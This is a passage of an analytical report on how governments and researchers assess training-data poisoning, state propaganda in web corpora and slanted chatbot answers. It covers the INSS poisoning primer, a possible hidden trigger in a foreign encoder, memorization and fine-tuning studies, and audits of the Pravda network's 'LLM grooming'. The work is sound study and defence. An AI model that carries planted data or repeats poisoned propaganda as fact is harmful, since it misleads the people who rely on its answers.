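ANSSI also noted that some models have censorship built in from the start, but said this was outside its remit. VIGINUM tracks foreign campaigns that spread misleading claims, which is a somewhat different problem. Both agencies belong to the same secretariat under the French prime minister, so they could presumably share findings. But neither report gives buyers a test result showing whether a foreign model slants its answers.

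### Sovereignty over data that leaves

The Commission's *Data Union Strategy*, published in November 2025, aims to give European AI developers more data, simplify the rules and safeguard the EU's "data sovereignty". To safeguard that sovereignty, it proposes guidelines for judging whether other countries treat European data fairly, protection for sensitive non-personal data, and a toolbox against data leaks. These measures mainly concern data that leaves Europe and what foreigners do with it.

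None of this checks whether the data is sound, although the strategy could help indirectly by giving developers more data from institutions they can question.

The European Commission uses a similar phrase, "digital sovereignty", in the Democracy Shield to mean less dependence on foreign companies. It gives this as a reason to explore European social media platforms.

### Who decides what counts as manipulation

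European officials often say that they protect the process of public debate and don't enforce a doctrine. EEAS says that sanctions "do not regulate content creation or criminalise speech" but target the people and resources behind an operation. It also says that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, addresses platforms' failures rather than regulating narratives. How closely practice matches these descriptions depends on who makes each decision and who can overturn it.

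| Decision | Who makes it | Main check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A campaign counts as FIMI | EEAS analysts | Published definition and methods |
| A campaign counts as foreign digital interference in France | VIGINUM | Legal definition and an ethics committee |
| A person or outlet goes on the sanctions list | EU governments, unanimously | Challenge in the EU courts |
| A non-EU channel loses its license | National media regulator | National courts |
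| A platform removes an account | The platform | Complaint procedures under the Digital Services Act |
| A high-risk system meets the poisoning duty | Usually the developer | Inspection by national authorities |

France has the narrowest definition. Its decree covers only operations that involve a foreign state or other foreign entity, even indirectly, and that aim to spread claims deliberately, massively, and artificially or automatically. The claims must be "manifestly inaccurate or misleading" and liable to harm the nation's fundamental interests. The accurate report of a cracked dam would probably fall outside this definition even if fake accounts spread it, although "misleading" leaves some room for argument.

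VIGINUM works from publicly accessible content. It can expose a campaign but cannot order anyone to delete a post. According to a hearing record from the Assemblée nationale, the Conseil d'État and the data protection authority made sure that the rules governing the agency were precise and didn't infringe individual freedoms. The Conseil d'État is France's highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser, and one of its members chairs VIGINUM's ethics committee.

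The EU definition is looser. It doesn't require false content, and "values" could cover a great deal. Analysts must still find manipulative and coordinated behavior, which does limit the definition, but they work for a diplomatic service whose job is to advance EU foreign policy. Kallas, who signed the foreword, is also on the report's list of people targeted by campaigns. Most of the channels on the service's map of FIMI networks are "state-aligned", a label for accounts it could not attribute to a state. The map links channels that appear in the same incidents, so a sincere blogger who kept sharing the same stories could plausibly end up on it.

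Calling something FIMI has no legal effect by itself, but sanctions can freeze assets, cut off web hosting and stop an outlet from broadcasting. EU governments adopt sanctions through a political process that draws partly on intelligence, so outsiders may not be able to examine all the evidence. But every government has a veto, and anyone on the list can go to court. RT France challenged the EU's March 2022 ban on RT and Sputnik and lost that July, when the EU's General Court found the temporary ban proportionate.

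The statement that sanctions don't regulate content is narrowly accurate because the ban doesn't depend on the content of any particular article. But the ban covers everything the outlet broadcasts, including accurate reports. Supporters can argue that an outlet under the permanent control of a government at war isn't an ordinary news source. Even so, the ban goes further than a rule about fake accounts would, because readers lose access to content based on who produced it.

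The Democracy Shield could extend this approach. The European Commission wants the board of EU media regulators to draw up common criteria for acting against "rogue" media services from outside the EU that threaten public security, but the Commission doesn't define "rogue". Vague criteria could let regulators restrict channels for the opinions they air, and would make decisions harder to predict and challenge.

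The claim about process is stronger for AI training. The AI Act doesn't list forbidden opinions, and the public summary doesn't require developers to remove any outlet's articles. The rules on bias do involve values, but they are mainly about discrimination and risks to people's health, safety and rights, not loyalty to the EU. A European developer can train on harsh criticism of the Commission, whereas a Chinese developer has to filter out text that harms the national image.

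Officials can still slip from judging a model against the facts to judging it against a political outlook. In a footnote, VIGINUM cites an analysis showing that a model from Alibaba doesn't reflect "the Western worldview" on some political subjects. China's security ministry later made the opposite complaint about models that lean toward Western perspectives. The French remark, though, has no legal consequences.

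Developers would face the same problem if they used European reports to clean their data. EEAS describes deceptive websites, which a developer could reasonably exclude or give less weight. It also lists claims that hostile campaigns spread, for example that the EU is subservient to the United States or that the Democracy Shield is authoritarian. Many Europeans sincerely believe one or the other. A filter built from that list would remove their writing along with the propaganda, even though no European law requires it.

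## Sorting official warnings by harm, adversary and remedy

An Israeli think tank and the governments of Taiwan, South Korea and Russia have published less about training data than China, the United States or the EU. They are still useful for comparison because each has a slightly different concern.

### An Israeli primer on poisoning

The fullest Israeli account is from the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS). *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) is written for security officials and engineers. Israel's National Cyber Directorate and the Defense Ministry's research arm supported the project, but the primer isn't an official warning from either.

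Hershkovitz compares an AI system to a three-story building, with data on the ground floor, the algorithm above it and the application at the top. A false inspection record for a dam could enter the data, change what a model learns and mislead an engineer who uses the application. In Hershkovitz's view, poisoning differs from ordinary propaganda because it can work without people reading the planted text, as long as a model absorbs it.

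The primer's list of adversaries includes states, their contractors, insiders, business rivals, criminals, activists and hobbyists. It even includes artists who use Nightshade, a tool that alters pictures to spoil models trained on them without permission.

Some of the primer's evidence is weaker than its tone suggests. Hershkovitz argues that 3–5% of the workers who label training data could skew a model if they cooperated. The argument rests partly on an analogy with a study in which 25–35% of responses on a crowdwork site looked unreliable. But careless workers don't coordinate, so the study is better evidence of sloppy data than of a likely attack. The primer also presents four cases as real-world incidents, but two of them (the Wikipedia and LAION attacks, and the altered warfarin data) were researchers' demonstrations of what an attacker could do.

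Hershkovitz writes that attacks on deployed language models "remain largely theoretical", but also that poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". France's ANSSI knew of no tampering with a generative model's training data in February 2026, which is closer to the first statement.

INSS gives more cautious advice. It wants agencies to require provenance and integrity controls when someone creates a dataset, not only when a model goes into service. It also recommends exercises in which analysts receive plausible but unreliable AI answers, and procedures based on the assumption that some poisoning will succeed. That assumption seems sensible, since Hershkovitz reports that many detectors do little better than chance when poisoned samples make up less than 1% of the data.

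Hershkovitz also points out that permanent logs can conflict with privacy laws that give people a right to have their data deleted.

### Taiwan's tests of Chinese chatbots

Taiwan's top intelligence agency, the National Security Bureau, worked with two law enforcement bodies to test five Chinese chatbot apps and announced the results on November 16, 2025. The apps were DeepSeek, Doubao, Yiyan, Tongyi and Yuanbao, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan warns of biases, data breach in Deepseek, other Chinese AI* (2025).

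Half of the inspection covered the apps' security. Tongyi violated 11 of 15 indicators, and DeepSeek violated eight, the fewest of the five apps. All five asked for users' locations and collected screenshots. These are reasons to keep an app off a work phone, but they don't show whether its training data is sound.

The other half used ten indicators to assess what the chatbots wrote. The bureau found bias and disinformation, but its examples show different kinds of fault. "Taiwan is currently governed by the Chinese central government" is false. "Taiwan is not a country" is Beijing's position on Taiwan's status, which governments dispute. Avoiding words such as "democracy" is an omission, and a chatbot could do it without saying anything false.

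The bureau concluded that the models' "data systems" are subject to Chinese political censorship and control. As with CAISI's scores for Kimi, the answers alone can't show where the slant came from. China's standards are better evidence, since they call for developers to remove prohibited political content before training.

Neither Focus Taiwan nor the Taipei Times (2025) gives the number of questions or the share of biased answers, so readers can't compare the results with the percentages that CAISI published for DeepSeek and Kimi. Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom group, provides some outside support for the general finding. It tested DeepSeek, Ernie (another name for Yiyan) and Qwen, and its *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes current Chinese models as "fed by propaganda" and designed to prevent users from getting around censorship.

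Taiwan banned DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025. The Ministry of Digital Affairs mainly cited the risk of information leaking across the border, and relied on 2019 rules on products that endanger national cybersecurity. According to reports of the November tests, no public sector ban covered the other four apps. But a few days later, Deputy Digital Minister Isabel Hou told legislators that government agencies were prohibited from using any AI application developed in China, according to a second Taipei Times (2025) report. Hou may have been reading the 2019 rules as already covering all of these applications.

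Taiwan is also building its own supply of text. Taiwan's Central News Agency (2026), citing Nikkei Asia, describes an effort to develop local models to counter the large amount of Chinese content in other models' training data. China has about 60 times Taiwan's population, so even a neutral crawler would probably collect far more mainland text. Taiwan's complaint resembles that of China's security ministry about Western perspectives.

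The digital ministry's "sovereign" training corpus had reached 6.5 billion tokens by December 2026, about ten times its size a year earlier, according to the Taiwanese edition of The Epoch Times (2026), a newspaper strongly hostile to Beijing. That is about 0.3% of the two trillion tokens used to train one version of Llama 2. A developer could use the corpus to adapt an existing model, but the model might keep much of what it had learned from other text.

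### South Korea's warning about DeepSeek

South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) issued a similar warning nine months before Taiwan's tests. Interaksyon's *South Korea spy agency says DeepSeek ‘excessively’ collects personal data* (2025), a Reuters report, describes the agency's complaints that DeepSeek collected typing patterns that could identify people, stored Korean users' data in China and used everything they typed to train its models. The NIS asked government agencies to take precautions, and some ministries blocked the app.

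A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that Beijing protects data privacy by law and would never ask a company to collect or store data illegally. The spokesperson didn't address the slant of the answers.

On that subject the NIS gave three examples, which The Asia Business Daily's *Kimchi Origin* lists.

| Subject | Answer in Korean | Answer in Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin of kimchi | A Korean food | From China, not Korea |
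| Dano festival | A traditional Korean festival | A traditional Chinese festival |
| Legitimacy of China's Northeast Project | Views differ because of disputes over history | A legitimate initiative that serves China's interests |

The NIS said that ChatGPT and Clova X, a Korean chatbot, gave the same answers in every language. Reuters repeated the kimchi question and got the results the NIS had described.

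Two of the examples are weaker evidence than they look. The usual Chinese word for kimchi, *paocai*, also covers Chinese pickled vegetables, and the Dano festival shares its written name with China's Dragon Boat Festival. A model could give both Chinese answers simply because the questions mean something slightly different in Chinese. The third example, the Northeast Project, is stronger evidence. This Chinese state research program angered Koreans by claiming for Chinese history ancient kingdoms that they regard as Korean. DeepSeek's answers endorsed the project in both English and Chinese, and hedged only in Korean.

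### Foreign parts in a Korean national model

The South Korean government is also paying for domestic alternatives through a competition run by its science ministry. Entrants must build their models "from scratch", and according to Digital Today, the ministry has stressed that fine-tuning a foreign model doesn't count.

By early January 2026, several entrants faced accusations of borrowing. Developers noticed that a Naver Cloud model's vision encoder, which turns images into numbers the model can use, was nearly identical to one from Alibaba. The Asia Business Daily reports that Naver acknowledged using the encoder and weights from Qwen 2.5 but said it could replace them at any time. Digital Watch's *AI sovereignty test in South Korea reaches a critical phase* adds that the model's audio components drew on OpenAI technology. The ministry therefore had to decide whether "from scratch" applied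 only to a model's core or to every major part.

On January 15 it announced Naver Cloud's elimination. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* reports that the company failed the sovereignty requirement because of the encoder weights. NC AI was also eliminated, while LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026).

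The head of another startup had made a more serious charge against Upstage, suggesting that its Solar Open 100B model was derived from a model by China's Zhipu AI. At a public session on January 2, Upstage showed its training logs, experimental data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), according to KoreaTechDesk. The accuser apologized. The provenance records settled the dispute, but they covered how Upstage built the model and could not show whether every document it learned from was sound.

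The reported dispute over the foreign encoder was about independence, and nobody in these accounts accused Alibaba of planting anything in it. Security could also be a reason to exclude such an encoder, since a hidden trigger in an image might affect any model that uses the encoder. But a Korean company could train a model from scratch on poisoned web text and still meet the requirement.

### Russia's abandoned rule on domestic data

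Russia came closer to a direct rule on the origin of data. www1.ru's *The Ministry of Digital Development has published a draft law* (2026) describes a March 2026 proposal to require "sovereign" and "national" models to use data from Russian sources. Companies objected that no existing Russian model could qualify because all used foreign components and open datasets.

Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that the government removed the rule in June, along with a requirement that only Russian citizens develop such models. Articles based on the March draft are therefore a poor guide to the law President Putin signed in July.

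Under that law, a sovereign model must remain under a Russian company's full control throughout its life, while a national model may include foreign open-source components. Both must run in Russian data centers and comply with Russian law and "traditional" moral and spiritual values. Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026) reports that developers will get access to state data for training. Most of the law took effect on September 1, but the requirements for both types of model start in March 2027, and existing systems have until September 2032 if they process and store their data in Russia. The government can reserve state information systems for sovereign and national models, according to Interfax (2026).

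The values test doesn't exist yet. *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) describes a plan that the digital ministry is drafting with the FSB (Russia's domestic security service) and another security agency. Developers would disclose their model's architecture and filters, and accredited laboratories would question the model and try to get around its safeguards. The ministry would then decide whether the model passed.

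Such a test would not reveal much about training data, and many Russian models are built on Chinese ones. Kuteynikov and Popovets point out that Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro using Qwen weights. Alibaba publishes those weights but not the text used to train them, so neither Yandex nor a Russian inspector could trace that text. A source quoted by the Russian news outlet RBC nevertheless thought that Yandex's model would qualify as national. In South Korea, by contrast, using a Qwen encoder was enough to disqualify Naver.

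### The warnings side by side

The table applies the four questions to each establishment. The last column suggests tests and does not report results.

| Source | Harm | Adversary and reach | Remedy and where it acts | What would show that it works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China, security ministry | Wrong answers, sabotage, "ideological infiltration" | Marketers posting online, and possibly foreign forces | Tracing sources, at collection | Fewer planted pages behind chatbot answers |
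| China, internet regulator | Prohibited or unreliable content | Anyone who publishes or supplies text | Sampling and filtering, before training | Share of harmless test documents caught |
| US, cybersecurity agencies | Altered data | Insiders, and outsiders who change web pages | Hashes, signatures and logs, from collection onward | Share of test alterations detected |
| US, distillation advisory | Copied abilities | Six Chinese companies with query access | Blocking or altering answers, after release | Less copying, with few customers wrongly flagged |
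| US, neutrality order | Untrue or slanted answers | The developers themselves | Contract terms, at purchase | The same questions before and after the order |
| EU, influence analysts | Manipulated public debate | Foreign networks on the open web | Exposure and sanctions, at publication | Fewer exposed sites in datasets and answers |
| EU, AI Act | Unsafe high-risk systems | Outsiders who can alter data or components | Developers' own measures, during development and use | Share of planted samples found |
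| Israel, INSS | Corrupted analysis and decisions | Almost anyone, including insiders | Early provenance checks, and exercises for users | Analysts who notice bad answers |
| Taiwan | Leaks, pro-Beijing answers | Chinese developers and authorities | Bans at the point of use, and a local corpus | Repeated tests with published rates |
| South Korea, NIS | Leaks, answers that vary by language | DeepSeek, through its own app | Warnings to agencies, at the point of use | Less government data sent to the app |
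| South Korea, science ministry | Dependence on foreign parts | None named | "From scratch" rule, at selection | Logs and weights that outsiders can check |
| Russia | Dependence, answers contrary to official values | None named | Ownership, location and values checks, before approval | Published questions and pass marks |

Most of these bodies want to know where material came from. An engineer following the Chinese standards, the NSA guide, the AI Act or the INSS primer could use much the same record for a given document. The officials would disagree more about which documents to reject than about what to record.

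The warnings also differ on whether the adversary can be domestic. The EU's concept of FIMI and France's narrower definition apply only to foreign interference, so neither would cover a domestic company that flooded the web with identical text. China's ministry emphasizes foreign forces, but the country's regulator aimed its campaign at domestic businesses and platforms. The NSA guide is useful against an attacker of any nationality, while the distillation advisory names only Chinese companies. INSS makes the least distinction between foreign and domestic threats, which is probably the best approach for an engineer, because a poisoned file does the same damage whoever made it.

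The amount of published evidence also varies, and more serious charges do not always come with more of it. The NIS made fairly modest claims about DeepSeek's answers but published questions that anyone could repeat. CAISI published rates for the slant it measured. Taiwan's bureau quoted the models' answers and drew a broader conclusion from them about the models' data. China's ministry raised the possibility of foreign poisoning without describing a case, and Russia is preparing a test but has not yet published its questions.

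### Classifying an accurate but unwelcome article

Suppose a foreign newspaper openly publishes an accurate report that officials hid a crack in a dam, and their government does not want people to read it.

In China the article could fail the regulator's standards, but it doesn't meet the security ministry's definition of poisoning, because nobody injected it to disrupt a model. The company's security engineers could therefore consider the article clean while its content reviewers treat it as prohibited.

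The American cybersecurity agencies wouldn't object if the newspaper was a reliable source and the saved copy matched the original. The neutrality order wouldn't exclude it from training either.

The EU's analysts wouldn't class the openly published article as FIMI, but they probably would if a foreign government copied it to 50 websites with invented owners. A European developer could train on the article in either case. If the government made the copies to influence models, they might also count as poisoning under Hershkovitz's definition, which requires intentional manipulation of the data but not falsehood.

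Taiwan's bureau and the South Korean NIS tested chatbots rather than classifying training documents, so they would encounter the article only through a chatbot's answers. If the dam was in China and a Chinese chatbot denied the crack, Taiwan's bureau would have reason to call the answer biased. If the chatbot admitted the crack in English but denied it in Korean, the NIS would find the difference when it compared answers across languages. South Korea's science ministry would have no reason to look at the article, because the ministry's "from scratch" rule concerns a model's components.

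Russia's March draft would have kept the article out of a sovereign model's training data only because it was foreign. The law as passed lets the developer use it, but the model's answers would still have to pass the legal and values assessment. An answer about a cracked dam might pass, but repeating an accurate foreign report about the Russian army would be riskier, since Russia has punished people for "discrediting" its armed forces since 2022.

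## Checking whether state propaganda has entered training data and changed models

A government that censors newspapers can also tell them what to print. For this propaganda to affect an AI model, it has to enter the archives that developers use for training, the model has to learn it, and the model's answers have to change as a result. People often cite evidence for one of these steps as if it proved all three. They also cite cases where a chatbot repeated a web page it had just retrieved, but these don't show that the model learned propaganda in training.

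*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) is the most thorough attempt to follow all three steps. Five of its six studies are on China, and the sixth compares 37 countries.

### How much state text is in the archives

Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl, for wording from two collections of state-coordinated media. One collection has 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government. The other has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. The researchers compared five-word sequences and counted a match when two documents shared enough of them that human readers generally suspected copying.

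About 3.1 million of the roughly 189 million documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX matched, or 1.64%. The dataset had already been deduplicated, so the remaining copies differed enough to survive that step. Between 3% and 24% of documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions matched, depending on the keyword, while documents about soccer and the weather matched at close to the overall rate.

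The researchers also say the matches outnumber Chinese Wikipedia pages by about 41 to 1, but this compares wording copied anywhere on the web with pages on a single site. When they made a fairer comparison by searching for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12 to 1, which is still large.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded every official website would still have kept most of the official wording. The match doesn't show why the other sites published that wording. A local business might have copied an announcement to look respectable, or a critic might have quoted a speech at length.

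In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted by website instead. They searched two large open web datasets for pages from known state media, defined broadly enough to include the BBC as well as RT, and found 118 million articles. Even so, state media supplied only 0.2–0.6% of the English pages in each crawl, about 1% of the Russian pages and 0.2% of the Chinese ones. The Chinese figure is far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found by matching text. The datasets differ, but a lower count by website makes sense if most copies of state media text are on other websites.

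The shares are much larger in some languages with little text online. State media supplied 7.8% of the Belarusian pages and 17.8% of the Uyghur ones. A little over half of those Uyghur state media pages, or about a tenth of all Uyghur pages, came from outlets under government editorial control. These outlets aren't necessarily controlled by China, because the 2025 classification that Li and colleagues used also treats the US agency behind Voice of America and Radio Free Asia as state-controlled.

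Controlled outlets' share of English-language state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Under an older classification, from 2022, it rose from 33% to 82%. Most of the recent jump happened because independent public broadcasters started blocking crawlers, while the number of pages from controlled outlets changed far less.

The pro-Russian Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat, has a smaller presence. DFRLab, an Atlantic Council research group that studies online influence campaigns, searched Common Crawl for the network's English-language site. Its *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, reports 37 archived articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site publishes a directory of its pages, which makes them easy for crawlers to collect.

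That is a thousandfold increase, but 40,000 pages would be only about one in every 50,000 pages in Common Crawl's June 2026 crawl, and the whole archive is many times larger. DFRLab predicts that this text "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The page count alone doesn't justify that confidence. The pages would matter more on a subject that hardly anyone else writes about, where a few dozen could make up most of a model's training text.

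Common Crawl's archive lacks some propaganda because of how the websites are built. Glassbridge, a network of sites run by Chinese public relations firms, loads its articles only after the page opens, so Common Crawl's crawler saved empty pages.

### What models have memorized

Companies rarely publish which pages they train on, but researchers can test whether a model has memorized a text by giving it the beginning and seeing whether it produces the rest.

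Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that were especially typical of Chinese state-coordinated media and gave several GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each. Depending on the model, between 3% and almost 10% of the completions were near copies of the original. That was at least as high as the rate for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX, so the models had probably seen the official wording in training. Because the researchers chose the phrases that models were most likely to have memorized, these rates can't be applied to China's state media as a whole.

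DFRLab ran a similar test on Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. The model was given the opening of a January 2023 RT article about supposed American bioweapons laboratories in Ukraine, and it reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023.

DFRLab found no trace of other campaigns in the model. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian operation Doppelgänger, but the model reproduced none of the text that DFRLab tried. It didn't reproduce Glassbridge's articles either, though it did recall a press release from the state broadcaster CGTN about an Iraq War documentary. Glassbridge sites had carried the release in a form that crawlers can read, but press releases usually run on many sites, so the model may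 have learned this one somewhere else.

The model's knowledge ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles, and DFRLab describes it as roughly two generations behind the leading models. The test therefore couldn't show whether any model has learned Pravda's text. DFRLab nevertheless says that training data "has already been compromised", though its only evidence in Pravda's case is the archive.

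Memory tests are also an imperfect guide to how a model will answer questions. A model might recite the RT article when given its first sentence and still answer correctly when someone asks whether the laboratories existed. But models memorize only a small part of their training data, so text they can't recite may still have influenced them.

### Whether the text changes answers

To test the effect on answers, Waight and colleagues trained separate copies of Llama 2 13B, a small open model originally trained on very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 additional Chinese documents. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar subjects and from the same years, and a third on ordinary Chinese web text. After identical chat training in English, each copy answered 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system.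 GPT-4o then judged whether the copy's answer or the original model's was more favorable to the Chinese government.

If the extra training had no effect, each copy should have given the more favorable answer about half the time. After 6,400 scripted articles, the figure was almost 80% for questions in Chinese. This measure counts a slightly more favorable answer the same as a slogan, so the figure doesn't mean that 80% of the answers were propaganda. Some of the changes were large, though. The original model answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered no and described China's socialist system as a form of democracy.

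All three kinds of text made the answers more favorable, but scripted news had the strongest effect. This suggests that the official script has an effect beyond that of the Chinese language and the choice of subject. The effect also spread to questions in other languages, most strongly traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese.

The experiment shows that state text can shift a model, but it does not measure how far such text has shifted commercial models. The added documents came last in training, and recent text tends to have more influence. The extra training for the scripted-news copy also used no other text, whereas matching documents made up only 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX.

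The researchers therefore looked for signs of the same effect in commercial models by asking each question in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, translated into one language to hide which language each was originally in. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese version more favorable 75.3% of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. With AI models as judges and a similar set of questions, the figure for China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus.

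The pattern also appeared with real people's questions about Xi or the Communist Party, which they had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. These tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues repeat the memorization, two-language and cross-country tests with newer models on a companion website, and they report in the *Nature* article that the results held.

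A difference between languages could have other causes. People who write in Chinese may be more positive about China without following a state script, and developers may train a model to answer more cautiously in one language than in another. Waight and colleagues accept that the results of each of the six studies have more innocent explanations, but argue that state media control best explains all six.

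Their last study compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers. They asked GPT and Claude models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language. The less press freedom a country had, according to the RSF index, the more the answers in its own language tended to favor the government compared with the English answers. In the countries with the most press freedom, the answers differed little between languages, or the national-language answers were slightly more critical.

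This result is a correlation. The researchers ruled out the explanation that some languages produce warmer answers in general, because the trend didn't appear when they asked about the United States and China in the same languages. But countries with less press freedom may also be poorer, have less text online or have stronger habits of deference toward officials. Any of these could affect what models learn, even without government-scripted articles.

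Waight and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o and found DeepSeek's answer more favorable to China on 99% of the questions. Both models' training data probably includes a lot of state-coordinated text, so the gap suggests that deliberate choices by a developer under Chinese rules can also greatly affect a model's answers. The researchers consider the influence of such text on the American models indirect and probably unintentional.

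### The Pravda network and "LLM grooming"

Arguments that there is a deliberate campaign mostly concern the Pravda network, which began in April 2022 and copies material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers into dozens of languages. VIGINUM traced the network to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, called the network's suspected targeting of AI models "LLM grooming".

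Propaganda in training data could plausibly change a model's answers. If nearly every page about a rumor in that data presents it as true, text that agrees with the rumor becomes the most likely continuation. This should work better for an obscure rumor than for the causes of the war in Ukraine, which millions of other pages discuss.

There is some evidence that Russian propagandists have thought of using propaganda to change AI models. At a Moscow roundtable in January 2025, John Mark Dougan, an American who makes pro-Kremlin fakes, said that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His fabricated stories have appeared on Pravda sites, but that isn't evidence that he runs the Pravda network or knows its operators' plans.

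NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. Each chatbot was given three prompts per claim, which were a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request meant to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of the 450 answers, the figure that made the network famous. They debunked it in 48.22% and did neither in 18.22%.

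A third of NewsGuard's prompts were written as if by a propagandist, and the overall figure doesn't separate them from ordinary questions. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a false claim but added a caution.

The 33% figure also doesn't show that the chatbots got the claims from Pravda. About 151 of the 450 answers repeated a claim, but only 56 answers linked to a Pravda article, and some of those may have been debunking it. So at least 95 or so answers repeated a claim without such a link, although two of the ten chatbots never cite sources. Since the network copies its stories from elsewhere, the chatbots could have found them elsewhere too. NewsGuard says the network infiltrates "retrieved data" but then explains the danger in terms of training, and its test can't distinguish claims a chatbot retrieved from claims it learned in training.

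NewsGuard's follow-up that May, *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), reported that chatbots failed to counter Pravda claims 24% of the time. That figure includes answers that neither repeated nor debunked a claim. Counted the same way, the March figure is about 52%. The chatbots may have improved, or the May claims may have been easier to counter.

### Why the chatbot audits disagree

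Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. In April 2025 they put 13 yes-or-no questions to four chatbots, repeating each one from Manchester and Bern, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, 34 (8%) linked to Pravda sites, and four did both.

The questions were quite different from NewsGuard's. Five used NewsGuard's claims but phrased them neutrally. Three were general, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The other five were about details found only in pro-Kremlin sources, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia. None of the prompts were written as if by a propagandist. The companies had also had nearly seven weeks to fix the problems NewsGuard had publicized.

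| Type of question | Answers | Answers linking to Pravda |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General | 96 | 0 |
| Based on NewsGuard's claims | 160 | 14 |
| Very specific | 160 | 20 |

Alyukov and colleagues attribute this pattern to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for the claim about 13 laboratories in Armenia finds mainly material from the people who invented it. The researchers argue that if grooming had worked broadly, Pravda links should also have appeared in answers to general questions.

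The argument is reasonable, but the evidence is limited. The study used only three general questions, and Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers and never linked to Pravda. The study is mostly about retrieval, so it can't rule out that Pravda text will influence a later model through training.

Data voids and deliberate manipulation can also occur together, because whoever invents a story is at first its only source. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target these voids, but they doubt that Pravda does, since it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not other media have covered the subject.

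Several groups ran larger or newer tests in 2026. The think tank Demos ran one on claims from a Russian organization under EU sanctions, described in InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). The Global Disinformation Index deliberately chose subjects without mainstream coverage for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO-affiliated research center, examined models' answers about Latvia's parliamentary election.

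| Test | Questions | Answers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, some in hostile prompts | 450 | 33.55% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 neutral questions | 416 | 5% supported a false claim |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned organization | 3,000 | About one in six supported or amplified the claims, 52% refuted them |
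| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects in data voids | 128 from each of two models | 70% and 71% repeated contested or false claims |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | The Latvian election | 18,263 | Cited hostile-state sources in 34.6% of Russian, 9.8% of English and 4.0% of Latvian answers |

The 34.6% in the last row measures citations, which may appear in an accurate answer, so it does not confirm NewsGuard's 33%. These citations did not become more common as the election approached. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues take this as a sign that the differences came mainly from how the assistants retrieve pages.

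In December, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) summarized a larger automated study with results closer to those of Alyukov and colleagues. The study found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested, especially in response to general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro blame the earlier alarm mainly on tests that used too few questions.

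High and low error rates can both be right, because they depend on which questions testers ask. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 questions about the war concern rumors that only propagandists have covered, and a chatbot gets seven of those wrong, along with 1% of the rest. A tester who asks only about the rumors would report an error rate of 70%, while one who asks all 1,000 questions would report about 1.7%. The AI companies know roughly what people ask, and Alyukov and colleagues want them to publish totals so that outsiders can judge how often users encounter such rumors.

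The language of a question also matters. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher and Carley, 2026) found that, when asked in a country's own language, AI systems cited its state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with similar traffic. Russia and China accounted for most of this gap. State outlets received about as many citations as their traffic would predict, while commercial outlets received only 61% of what theirs would. The gap therefore arose more because AI systems under-cited commercial news than because they over-cited state media.

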